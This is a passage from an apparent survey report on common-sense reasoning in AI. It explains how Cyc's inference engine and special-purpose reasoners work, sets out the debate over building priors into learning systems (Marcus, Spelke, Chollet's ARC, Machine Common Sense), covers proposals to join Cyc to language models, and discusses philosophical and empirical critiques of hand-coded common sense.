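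Another tool searches for existing assertions that seem to contradict the new one. A conflict often shows that the two assertions belong in different contexts, such as different years. The ontologist then puts each in the microtheory where it holds. Software speeds up the work, but a person checks every assertion for accuracy, generality and placement before it enters the knowledge base.

Users can also correct the knowledge base after a wrong answer. Lenat described a tool that takes the right answer from an expert and lists perhaps seven plausible statements, any of which would have led Cyc to that answer. The expert picks the true one without having to write CycL.

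### How an answer comes out

To show how the engine answers a question, Lenat and Marcus ask whether a person is smiling when they see their daughter take her first step.

The first task is to put the situation into logic. There is a person *p*, a daughter *d* and an event *e*. In *e*, *d* is walking and *p* sees it, and there is no earlier event in which *d* walked. The engine also has six common-sense axioms:

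| | Axiom |
|---|---|
| A1 | People love their children. |
| A2 | People are happy to learn that a loved one has achieved something important. |
| A3 | People smile when they are happy about something. |
| A4 | A child's first step is an important achievement. |
| A5 | If you see an event, you know who is doing what. |
| A6 | A person's daughter is one of their children. |

The method is refutation. The engine assumes the opposite of what it is trying to show, here that *p* is not smiling during *e*, and looks for a contradiction. At each step it matches two statements and derives a third. The argument can run as follows:

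1. A6 and A1 together give: people love their daughters.
2. Since *d* is *p*'s daughter, *p* loves *d*.
3. Since *p* sees *e*, A5 gives: *p* knows that *d* is walking.
4. Since *d* has never walked before, this is her first step, and by A4 an important achievement.
5. By A2, *p* is happy.
6. By A3, *p* is smiling.
7. This contradicts the assumption that *p* is not smiling, so the engine rejects the assumption and answers yes.

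Templates turn the steps into slightly stilted English for anyone who asks why.

The contradiction shows only that at least one of the statements is false. The engine rejects the assumption because it treats the other statements as true. But the axioms are true only by default, and some parents cry at moments like this, in which case A3 would be the false statement. The result therefore strongly supports the conclusion that the parent is smiling but does not prove it.

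There is also a gap between steps 4 and 5. A2 applies only if *p* learns of the achievement, and A5 establishes only that *p* knows *d* is walking. A parent who wrongly believed the child had already walked at nursery might not react the same way. Even for a question this simple, a complete version would need more axioms about what parents know of their children's lives.

### Making it fast

A program that tries to match every statement with every other one soon has far too many combinations to search. Most builders of such systems avoid this by restricting the language, often to triples. Lenat's team kept the expressive language and separated what the system knows from how it can reason about it efficiently.

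Cyc stores the same knowledge in more than one form. Every assertion is written in CycL at what the team calls the epistemological level. At the heuristic level, Cyc keeps redundant copies in special formats, each with a program designed to reason quickly with that format. Cyc had 20 of these programs in 1989 and now has more than 1,100.

One of Cyc's special-purpose reasoners handles relations that form chains. Dogs are canines, canines are mammals, mammals are animals, and about a dozen such links lead from dogs to things that are at least partly tangible. A general program would have to find the whole chain each time. The special-purpose reasoner computes all the chains in advance and stores the results, so it can answer in one step. It determines whether Austin is in the Milky Way the same way. Narrower reasoners solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations.

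Each reasoner that could make progress on a problem submits an estimate of how long it will take. The system starts with the most efficient one, which may pass smaller problems to the others. The system interrupts any reasoner that overruns its estimate and stops when the time allowed for the question runs out. Cycorp puts about 90% of the effort into this kind of work, 9% into rules for deciding whether to change tactics (for example, by trying to disprove a statement instead of proving it), and 1% into rules for considering a different strategy altogether.

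If Cyc is still too slow in a new application, the staff show its reasoning to people who do the task quickly and ask how they avoid so many steps. The staff often turn the answer into a new special reasoner.

For decades, Cyc kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. In principle it could work on any question, but Lenat reported in a 2023 footnote that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The team had switched it off about ten years earlier, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

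The first-step proof shows why a conclusion follows, but Cyc has to reach such conclusions through its special reasoners, which are programs that people wrote for particular kinds of problems. If none of them fits a problem, Cyc can fail to find an answer that follows from its own assertions. Its ability to answer new questions therefore depends on these programs as well as on the knowledge base.

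### One rule for 50 million statements

The purpose of all this is to cover situations that nobody described in advance. Suppose someone asks whether a moose can also be a mouse. An ontologist could have entered "no moose is a mouse", but would then have needed a similar statement for every other pair of animals and plants. For the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, the number of pairs is

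10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

or about 50 million. Lenat and Marcus give a figure of about a hundred million because they square 10,000, which counts each pair twice.

Cyc's staff connected it to the Linnaean taxonomy, the standard classification of living things into nested groups called taxa. They then added one rule, which assumes that two taxa have no members in common unless one is a specialization of the other. To compare moose and mouse, the engine checks whether a series of links leads from either one to the other. It finds none, so it assumes that no moose is a mouse. A series of links does lead from moose to mammal, so the rule does not apply to that pair.

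When biologists discover a new species of beetle, someone only needs to add it to Cyc's taxonomy. The inference engine can then conclude, without any examples, that the beetle is not a moose, an oak or any of thousands of other things. A learner with no prior could not do this, however many other pairs of categories it had been trained on.

The rule depends on the taxonomy being complete. If someone forgot to link a new beetle to the beetle family, the engine would conclude that it was not a beetle. A person who noticed the error could correct it by adding the link.

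The rule about narrowed pipes also applies to blood vessels, roads and drinking straws, and Cycorp reports using it in medical and oil-industry applications. Lenat described a weaker version of the taxonomy rule for occupations. Cyc had about a thousand of them, and a general assertion that different occupations are mostly unrelated meant it didn't need a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

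In all these cases, an ontologist has already done the generalizing by deciding that the rule should cover all taxa, or everything that flows through a conduit. The engine then applies the rule to new cases. Cyc reasons mainly by deduction, but it can also generalize from examples. Cycorp describes this as using the entire knowledge base as a "symbolic learning bias", which is a prior in the sense used here.

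### Long arguments

Rules that are only usually true become a problem when an argument uses many of them. Cycorp reports that Cyc's arguments are often hundreds or even thousands of steps long. If each step holds 99 times in 100 and errors are independent, the chance that every step of a 100-step argument holds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table gives the chance for other lengths, and for steps that fail a tenth as often.

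| Steps | Each holds 99 times in 100 | Each holds 999 times in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

These figures understate the reliability of many real arguments. Some steps have practically no exceptions, such as arithmetic or "dogs are mammals", and a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it fails. Still, Lenat and Marcus warn that logic can lead to errors when a chain is very long and each step is only usually true. Cyc cannot calculate how reliability falls along a chain by multiplying, because most of its assertions no longer have numbers attached.

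Cycorp replies that Cyc compares arguments instead of relying on one. It accepts that even deduction is unsound when the premises are true only by default, and gives this as a reason for presenting several answers with the arguments for and against each. If a step in an argument fails because of an exception that is in the knowledge base, Cyc can use the exception to build a more specific opposing argument, which will win. A second argument for the same conclusion also helps. If two 100-step arguments were independent, at least one would hold about 60% of the time, though in practice they would probably share some premises.

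Cyc's inference engine compares arguments for and against a conclusion. If nobody has entered the relevant exception, the engine finds no opposing argument and accepts the faulty one. This is most likely to happen in the unforeseen situations that Lenat wanted common sense to handle.

Checking against data can catch some of these errors. On the podcast, Lenat described a project that used Cyc to look for explanations of statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of which were noise. One explanation ran from a mutation through an altered protein and about ten further steps to early osteoporosis. Lenat said that a 20-step chain like this deserved no more trust than the original correlation. But he added that if Cyc could find no chain at all, the correlation was probably noise, and that a chain could yield predictions to test. This one predicted that patients with the mutation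 would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the patients' records. Raised levels would support the chain somewhat, while normal levels would count strongly against it.

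## The case for building structure into systems that learn

Lenat wanted people to give a machine millions of statements before it did much learning of its own. Other researchers agree that a learner needs something to start from, but would have it learn nearly all of those statements itself. They make two arguments, and a researcher can accept either without the other. The first, about form, is that a system must be able to apply a rule to anything of the right kind, including things it has never encountered. The second, about content, is that a system should start with a few expectations about objects, agents, number and space.

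### Rules that apply to anything

The best-known argument about form comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked neural networks as a theory of the mind. They pointed out that any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They contrasted this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. Someone could memorize the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still have no idea how to say that it is raining.

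Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by arguing that sentences have parts and that speakers know the patterns in which the parts combine. With two noun phrases and one verb, the pattern "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase" gives four sentences. With 100 noun phrases and 50 verbs, it gives 100 × 50 × 100 = 500,000, and a speaker who knows the pattern and the 150 items can produce them all. They argued that thoughts have parts in the same way and that thinking works on those parts. They accepted that a neural network could implement such a system, much as circuits implement a computer program, but objected that the network theories of the time did not explain why abilities come in groups like this.

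They also noted that vocabulary does not work this way. A person can know the word "cat" without knowing what to call a deciduous conifer. The same is true of everyday facts, since a person cannot infer that barns have roofs from knowing that horses have heads. The argument therefore supports building in a way of combining parts, but not building in facts.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had already often tried to put structured representations into neural networks, and concluded that structure could not be the main point of disagreement. That left open whether a designer has to build in the structure or a network can learn it.

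Marcus had long argued that some structure must be built in from the start. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) describes a network trained to return the binary numbers 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100 unchanged. People given these examples quickly conclude that the output always equals the input. A multilayer perceptron, a simple standard network, learns the four examples and typically copies 1110 correctly too, but it turns 1111 into 1110. Every number it trained on ended in 0, so it gives 0 as the last digit whatever the input. In Marcus's 1998 experiments, adding layers or units did not help.

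This is the same problem as the garden chair. "Copy all four digits" and "copy the first three and write 0" both fit the examples, but people prefer to copy all four because they assume every position works the same way. An engineer can build that assumption into the network by using the same weights at every position, so that what it learns about the first three digits also applies to the fourth. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, share weights across an image in a similar way. Marcus called this single prior "massively valuable".

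Ordinary programs go further by using variables. A programmer who writes f(x) = x has defined the output for every x, including values the program has never handled. Marcus considered operations over variables the only known way to work reliably with knowledge this general. He also cited an experiment in which he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants syllables in an ABB pattern, such as "la ta ta". The infants recognized the pattern in entirely new syllables. This is good evidence that people generalize over variables early, but weaker evidence that they are born able to, since the infants had heard seven months of speech. Marcus added that later work had found similar abilities in newborns.

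The copying example is also weaker evidence than it seems that designers must build in structure. Language models trained on much more varied data can copy such strings easily, so a network can learn this prior from other data. Marcus acknowledged that variables are only a partial solution because they do not explain how a system learns, so he proposed hybrids of neural networks and symbols.

Even if every learner needs variables, it does not follow that people must write down millions of assertions. A spreadsheet, for example, has variables and operations over them but no everyday knowledge. Marcus thought a robust system would need a great deal of such knowledge, and guessed that an average person knows or would recognize millions or tens of millions of facts, which is close to Lenat's later estimate. But he expected a machine to learn most of them, since nobody is born knowing that lighters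 start fires, and new gadgets keep appearing.

Marcus also thought that a system could derive many everyday facts from more general ones. One of his examples of a derivable fact is that water in a kettle with the lid on can come out only through the spout. With Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue, he had written general axioms about containers, including that two objects cannot overlap in space, that a quantity of liquid has a fixed volume but no fixed shape, and that a closed container completely surrounds a cavity. He suggested that a machine might start with a few such axioms and learn the rest, though he knew of no system that could learn them.

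### Core knowledge

Developmental psychologists have tried to find out which expectations people start with. *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) describes four systems, for objects, agents, number and geometry, and a possible fifth for social groups. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023) lists six, for objects, places, number, forms, agents and social beings.

The object system rests on the principles that objects move as connected wholes, follow unbroken paths, and affect each other's motion only when they touch. Researchers have found some of the resulting abilities in newborn babies and newly hatched chicks with no visual experience. The other systems are similarly general. Infants expect agents to pursue goals efficiently, and can tell large groups of things apart by number if the ratio is big enough. Young children who have lost their bearings use the shape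 of a room to reorient themselves, and sometimes ignore a coloured wall that would help.

Elizabeth Spelke argues for starting with these systems because a child who could not pick out objects, people and places would have nothing to attach further knowledge to. The systems leave out nearly everything in Cyc. Kinzler and Spelke reported that five-month-olds have no separate systems for food, animals or tools, or for things that are not objects, such as piles of sand. So core knowledge does not cover Lenat's example of the peanut butter and the table.

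Core knowledge can also be wrong. Its principles about objects fail at the scale of particles, but physicists have learned to reason without them. So core knowledge acts as a soft bias, at least for adults who study physics.

Not everyone accepts that babies are born with these systems. In *How do babies come to know what babies know?* (2024), Moore and Lewkowicz objected that Spelke assumes that evolution supplies core knowledge and does not explain how it develops. This matters for machine learning because, if babies acquire this knowledge in their first months, a machine might be able to acquire it too. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues argued that machines need "start-up software" for intuitive physics and psychology, but took no position on whether children are born with it or learn it very early.

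### Chollet's list of priors

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors and experience. A high score on a task is weak evidence of intelligence if the developers could achieve it with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data. A fair test must therefore list the priors it assumes, and Chollet wanted these to match core knowledge, which people are born with.

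His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consisted of 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three example pairs of input and output grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The table compares the priors that ARC assumes with everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff would write down but ARC does not require.

| Prior | What ARC assumes | What it leaves out |
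|---|---|---|
| Objects | Cells can form objects, which persist behind others and can affect what they touch | Half a table is not a table |
| Goals | A change can be the result of pursuing a goal efficiently | People smile when they are happy |
| Number | Counting, comparing, adding and subtracting, up to about 10 | Metal is worth more than its ore |
| Geometry | Lines, symmetry, rotation, inside and outside | Barns have roofs |

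Chollet thought even the prior about goals might not be strictly necessary. He argued for keeping the list of priors short because evolution passes information into genes very slowly, and only if the information affects survival and stays true for a very long time. The fact that objects are solid meets both conditions, but few everyday facts do.

This argument is about what people are born with, and a developer who wants a useful machine has no reason to accept the same limit. Marcus pointed out that computers have gigabytes of memory, and thought researchers should ask which priors would best prepare a system to learn, not how few it could manage with. Chollet himself wanted fair tests to assume only core knowledge and developers of general AI to hard-code it, but these two recommendations need separate support.

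A short list can still be hard to program. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) describes the core knowledge behind ARC as "enormously open-ended", since even deciding which cells make up an object can depend on context. Chollet listed among ARC's weaknesses that it may not capture core knowledge properly. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on a symbolic solver for ARC, proposes that core knowledge structures should also serve as a foundation for learning more complex knowledge.

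### A game without familiar cues

People learn new video games far faster than machines usually have. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tried to measure how much of this difference comes from prior knowledge. They designed a game in which a player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, takes a key and reaches a door. They then made versions in which things looked different but the game worked the same way. For each version they recruited 120 people online, who played without instructions and could take part only once.

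| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks replace the key, door, spikes and enemies | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| The same, with decoy blocks that hide which ones matter | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Textures hide where a player can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All these cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

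In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 players did when both were plain blocks. Players did worse with misleading cues than with none, taking 6.1 minutes when the dangers looked like coins and ice cream and the ladder looked like fire.

Dubey and colleagues concluded that general priors (for example, that distinct objects are worth exploring and that similar things behave alike) matter more than specific ones (for example, that keys open doors). The total times exaggerate this difference, because the versions without the general cues also lacked specific ones. Hiding the objects' identities added 2.5 minutes, and also hiding their locations added another 3.4. Hiding where players could walk or climb added 2.9 minutes, and also removing similarity cues added another 2.9. On these figures, specific everyday knowledge helped almost as much as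 general knowledge. The average for the hardest version is also less reliable, because many players gave up.

To test whether the changes had simply made the game harder to see, the researchers ran a learning program on a smaller version. Hiding the identity of objects, their locations or the places to climb did not significantly affect the program's performance. Removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers attributed this to the program's convolutional network, which has a built-in bias toward treating similar-looking things alike.

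The experiment shows that prior knowledge speeds up learning, as Lenat thought. It does not show how a learner should get that knowledge, since the players were adults who had learned about keys and spikes long before. Prior knowledge hurt players in one game that Dubey and colleagues built, which had a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

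### Machine Common Sense

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded attempts to build core knowledge into machines through its Machine Common Sense programme, announced in 2018. Some teams were to build systems that would learn from simulated experience and match what children up to 18 months old expect of objects, agents and places. Others were to build a system that would learn common sense by reading the web and answer questions about everyday situations. Neither plan depended on writing assertions by hand on Cyc's scale.

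Researchers test a system's expectations with a method borrowed from infant psychology. They show it a plausible scene and an implausible one, and check whether it rates the implausible one as more surprising. In 2021 Tianmin Shu and colleagues, including Spelke, used this method in AGENT, a test of reasoning about agents. They compared a neural network with a model that had built-in knowledge of objects, physics and how agents weigh effort against reward. The network did well on the kinds of scene it was trained on but worse on new kinds, while the structured model generalized well. In the same year, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues found that neural networks failed the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a similar test based on infant studies.

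These results support built-in structure when data is scarce. The networks trained only on scenes made for the tests, so the results provide little evidence about whether a much larger model could learn the same expectations from broader data.

### Joining Cyc to a language model

Marcus had criticized purely neural systems for years, and Lenat came to see language models as a possible partner for Cyc. According to an obituary that Marcus wrote, the two had drafted nearly 40,000 words on the lessons of Cyc before Lenat fell ill. Lenat then wrote a shorter paper that Marcus helped him polish, and it appeared a few weeks before his death in 2023. In it, Lenat and Marcus proposed five ways to combine the two kinds of system:

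1. Cyc checks a language model's answers and rejects false ones.
2. Cyc generates true statements for training language models.
3. A language model suggests new assertions for Cyc.
4. Cyc draws further conclusions from a conversation and passes them to the language model.
5. Cyc supplies explanations that people can check.

Only some of these would make Cyc a prior for the language model. Checking answers after the model produces them could make the combined system more reliable, but it would not change how the model generalizes unless someone used the rejected answers for further training. Extra conclusions would likewise affect the current answer but not what the model has learned. Lenat and Marcus also suggested building such conclusions into training, which would affect learning.

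Using Cyc to generate training data is the clearest example of a prior, because it would change what the model favours before it is given a new task. Lenat and Marcus noted that a web search for whether people believe cats can breathe finds millions of pages on related questions but no answer, because nobody bothers to write the answer down. Cyc could produce millions or billions of such statements by reasoning forward from its assertions. It might also filter false statements out of the training data if it became better at understanding English.

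A billion statements would still be a small addition, about 0.01% of the ten trillion sentences that Lenat and Marcus estimate are on the internet. They would also have to choose which statements to generate, because Cyc can infer trillions of trillions of things that nobody needs to know, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. Lenat and Marcus did not report any experiments testing whether such training helps.

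When a language model suggests assertions, Cyc is the learner and its existing knowledge is the prior. Cyc would check whether it can already prove or disprove each suggestion, and whether an existing assertion could be strengthened to cover it. This is close to Lenat's original plan for learning at the fringe of what a system knows. The obstacle is translating English into CycL, Cyc's formal language. The Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether "you" had touched something blue in Paris on a particular day. The result looked almost right, but it had the date touching the object, and nothing in it stood for "you".

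Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such output more easily than it could translate English from scratch. Cyc could also turn its own assertions into English and ask the model to translate them back. Since the correct CycL is already known, every mistake would give the model a correction to learn from.

Explanations normally justify an answer that a system already has, so they don't act as priors. In the project on mutations and diseases, however, Cyc's explanations helped researchers decide which statistical links to take seriously. Favouring links with a plausible cause means applying a prior over hypotheses, even though Cyc's output looks like an explanation.

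### Later proposals

In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) accept much of this plan but want to replace Cyc, which is proprietary and relies on more than 1,100 reasoners. They propose s(CASP), an open-source system that starts from a question and works backwards through rules to find support for an answer. A language model translates between English and logic, and s(CASP) does the reasoning. Some of them have already built chatbots this way.

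The rules in s(CASP) can have exceptions, and a program can learn them from examples. After seeing that Tweety is a bird and flies, it learns that birds fly. After seeing that Pengu is a penguin and does not fly, it revises the rule:

`flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).`
`ab(X) :- penguin(X).`

The first line means that X flies if X is a bird and there is no proof that X is abnormal. The second means that penguins are abnormal in this respect. The designers supply only the form, a rule with possible exceptions, and the program learns the content from data. But s(CASP) only reasons with the rules it is given, so people, data or a language model must still supply millions of everyday rules.

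In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2026) instead proposes changing the text a language model reads. Software would analyse the text before training and add labels that make the relations in it explicit. Suppose that in a story Bob insults Joe, and Sue, who likes Joe, takes revenge on Bob. Bob gets the label "insulter", Joe gets "insulted" and "liked", and Sue gets "liker" and "avenger".

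A model could then learn the rule that people take revenge on anyone who insults someone they like. To apply it, the model has to find a combination of four labels: an insulter, a liker, and a third person who is both insulted and liked. Valiant shows that such rules can be learned in a reasonable amount of time. The rule has variables, as Marcus wanted, since it applies to any three people. The labelling software has to identify who did what to whom, but it does not have to include the fact that insults lead to revenge.

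The labels lose some information. If several people in a passage like different people, they do not record who likes whom.

Valiant also wants guarantees for conclusions that depend on several learned rules. If two rules each hold 90% of the time, a conclusion that needs both should hold at least 80% of the time, because their failures add up to at most 20%, even if they never coincide. Unlike multiplying the probabilities, this bound does not assume that errors are independent. But it gives no guarantee for a 100-step argument whose steps each hold 99% of the time, since the failures could add up to 100%.

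## Two cases against writing common sense by hand

Lenat and the advocates of built-in structure disagree about how much a machine should start with, but both assume that people could put most of common sense into statements. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and several others deny this. Many machine-learning researchers accept the assumption but object to writing the statements by hand, because they think a machine can learn common sense better from data. The two objections are hard to combine, because a machine would have little hope of learning common sense from text if nobody could put it into words.

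### Skill and background

In a joint essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart trace the idea they opposed back to the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. On that view, a brain and a suitably programmed computer are the same kind of device, one that produces intelligent behaviour by manipulating symbols according to formal rules.

In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Hubert Dreyfus argued that common sense is mostly knowing how to do things, not knowing that something is the case. His example, from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, was gift-giving. A return gift should come later than the original and differ from it, because handing back the same thing at once amounts to refusing it. That rule is easy to write down, but how much later and how different depend on the people and the occasion. Rules for judging the occasion would need further rules about when they apply, without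 end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress by relying on what he called the background, a practical grasp of situations that comes from living in them.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the brothers had described how such skill develops. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver goes by sound and feel and may be unable to state a rule. They also reported asking the chess master Julio Kaplan to play at about five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. One player is little evidence, and the result suggests only that good play doesn't require deliberate reasoning. Kaplan could have used stored rules without noticing.

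Chess also shows the limits of arguing from how people do things. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second, which no person does. A machine without human skills might likewise reach everyday conclusions in a different way from people.

Dreyfus did not expect neural networks to avoid the problem easily. A network has to generalize as people do, and he argued that what people treat as similar depends on their needs, their bodies and their way of life. In the terms of this report, he thought the human prior was largely practical and bodily. This is an objection both to Cyc and to the hope that a short list of built-in principles would be enough.

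### How much everyday reasoning is deduction?

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had spent years helping to formalize everyday knowledge before he turned against the effort in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). His main target was Patrick Hayes's proposal to write down everyday physics in logic before writing any programs. McDermott argued that this order makes sense only if much of everyday reasoning is deduction, or close to it, and he had come to believe that little of it is.

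Someone who comes home to a wet kitchen floor might conclude that the dishwasher has leaked. They cannot deduce this from what they know, since a spilled bucket would also explain the water, but a leak is the best explanation available. Similarly, someone who plans to catch a train by leaving at eight cannot deduce that the plan will work, because many things could go wrong.

Logicians had tried to extend deduction with rules that hold by default, but McDermott and his student Steve Hanks found a simple case that the leading versions could not handle. Fred is alive and a gun is loaded. Someone waits and then shoots Fred. Shooting with a loaded gun kills, and by default things stay as they are. People conclude that Fred dies, but the statements also fit a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Nothing explains the unloading, but each story contains one change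 that breaks the default, so a logic that only minimizes such changes does not favor the first.

The example showed that a set of true statements may not be enough to determine what to conclude from them. The conclusions also depend on the program that uses the statements, and Hayes had wanted to leave that program until later. Researchers have since devised logics that give the right answer, so the example did not show that logic must fail.

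Cyc's designers could accept much of this. Lenat and Marcus list deduction as just one of sixteen abilities that a trustworthy system needs, alongside induction, analogy and inference to the best explanation. They illustrate inference to the best explanation with a janitor who sees chairs like those in the room the night before and presumes they are the same ones. Cyc also weighs arguments instead of relying on proofs. But supporting these kinds of reasoning makes the project harder, because people must supply good methods for weighing arguments and finding explanations as well as millions of assertions.

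### Meaning and use

In 1991 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a long version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's case for Cyc, along with a reply by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. Smith objected that Lenat and Feigenbaum went straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to the details of building a system, skipping the theory needed to explain what it is for a symbol to mean something and how its meaning depends on use and circumstances.

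The content of the sentence "The meeting starts in ten minutes" depends on when someone says it, and a person who understands it will start looking for the room. A program could store the sentence and derive others from it without being able to work out when the meeting starts or go to it. Smith thought that understanding required this kind of involvement in the world that the symbols are about, which an encyclopedia lacks even if it is useful to readers who have it.

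Lenat had an answer to the part about circumstances. He wrote that some of Cyc's contexts last only for a single point in a conversation, when words like "now" and "he" have definite meanings. An assertion about the meeting could go into such a context. This gives the program somewhere to record the time, but something still has to connect the record to a clock and to the meeting. An ordinary computer can make such connections easily for times, but doing so is much harder for most other things people talk about.

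The two sides' disagreement about the missing theory was about method. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum had argued that AI is an empirical inquiry in which researchers must test their ideas on large problems. They saw no need to settle what meaning is before building something and finding out what it could do. This approach is reasonable if the builders agree in advance on what would count as failure.

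### Acting without a central model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built robots without a central store of statements. He explained why in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). His robot Allen had three layers of control that ran at the same time. The lowest kept it away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places its sensors had picked out. A higher layer could override a lower one, and no part of the robot held a complete model of the room.

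Another robot, Herbert, roamed the laboratory's offices collecting empty drink cans. Its arm moved until the hand had a finger on each side of a can. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, so it needed no message from the arm and no description of a can. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look again instead of keeping a description up to date.

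He supported this with an argument from evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that move and sense their surroundings well, whereas writing is only about 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that the hard part of intelligence is acting in the world, and that reasoning is fairly simple once that is in place. The inference is shaky because the time evolution took to produce an ability may not indicate how hard it is to engineer. His argument fits the fact that computers could do arithmetic long before they could walk, but it doesn't explain why conversation also took them much longer than arithmetic.

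The philosopher David Kirsh questioned how far the approach would extend in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). Sensors help with what is present, but people also think about absent things, compare possible plans and take other people's points of view. Kirsh argued that these activities require concepts. Much of what Lenat wanted to write down is of this kind, including the fact that Wellington outlived Napoleon, which no sensor could detect.

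### Does common sense need a body?

Lenat's general reply was that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for common sense. It is not sufficient because a robot with good eyes and hands could still know nothing about prisons, weddings or money. According to Ben Goertzel's essay *Post-Embodied AI*, Lenat and his team argued that a body is not necessary because people can list what they learn through their bodies and give the list to the machine. Lenat and Marcus were later more cautious. They wanted AI to be "sufficiently" embodied, and pointed out that many applications need little or no ability to see, move or touch.

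The two sides also argued over Madeleine, a sixty-year-old woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described. She had been blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands. She could not read Braille, and had learned about the world largely from books that others read to her. Sacks found her highly intelligent and eloquent. Lenat cited her as evidence that someone can acquire common sense without the usual bodily experience.

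Dreyfus replied that Madeleine was far from disembodied, since she had a front and a back, felt hunger and pain, and moved through space with other people's help. The sociologist Harry Collins, reviewing Dreyfus's book in 1996, thought her case showed how much a person can learn from a community's language with very little physical activity.

Madeleine's case is therefore evidence against the strongest claims about the body, but it does not clearly support Cyc either. She started with a human brain and learned from conversation and stories, not from a list of general rules. Her case fits at least as well with the view that a suitable learner could get common sense from ordinary language.

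### Whose common sense?

Even if people can state common sense, somebody has to choose the statements. In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), Alison Adam, a scholar of science and technology, argued that Cyc presented the outlook of a particular group, mostly educated American professionals, as what everybody knows. By default, the knowledge base described the world as Cyc's builders believed it to be, and it recorded other views as the beliefs of particular people or groups. Adam also agreed with Dreyfus that a system made of statements undervalues practical skill, which for her included much of the work that women have traditionally done.

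Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, tried to measure how much common sense people share. They collected 4,407 English statements and recruited 2,046 people online to rate 50 each, picked at random, which gave about 23 ratings per statement. Participants said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would.

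The researchers then scored each statement. If *p* is the share of people who agree with it, then

consensus = 2 × |*p* − ½|

which is 0 for an even split and 1 if everybody gives the same answer. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view. The overall score is the square root of consensus times awareness, so a statement needs both to score well. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, work through the example "Experience is imperative to run a country". Nineteen of 22 people agreed, which gives a consensus of 73%. Twenty-one of the 22 predicted the majority correctly, or 95%, and the overall score is 83%. "Eighty percent of success is showing up" did much worse. Only 12 of 21 people agreed with it, for a consensus of 14%.

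Plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest. Scores varied little with people's race or political leaning, according to *Commonsensicality*, an article from the researchers' own laboratory, CSSLab. This is some evidence against the idea that each social group has its own common sense, at least among these participants, who all answered in English on one American website.

Whiting and Watts measured how much people share as a group by looking for sets of people who gave the same answers to the same set of statements. Nobody had rated all the statements, so a statistical model filled in the missing answers. In a sample of 50 statements, about 8% of people shared the same answers on a quarter of them, and almost nobody did on half, according to *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides on the study (Liu, 2024). Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine,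 that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own".

These figures are less damaging to Cyc than they look. Agreement on a whole set of statements falls quickly even when each statement is popular. If 90% of people accepted each of 25 statements independently, only 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, would accept them all. Cyc needs each assertion to hold by default, not a crowd of people who agree on everything. The choice of statements matters too:

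| Source of the statements | Number |
|---|---|
| People asked directly, or asked to complete a sentence | 1,462 |
| Two commonsense knowledge bases, ConceptNet and ATOMIC | 1,278 |
| News articles, campaign emails and aphorisms | 1,667 |

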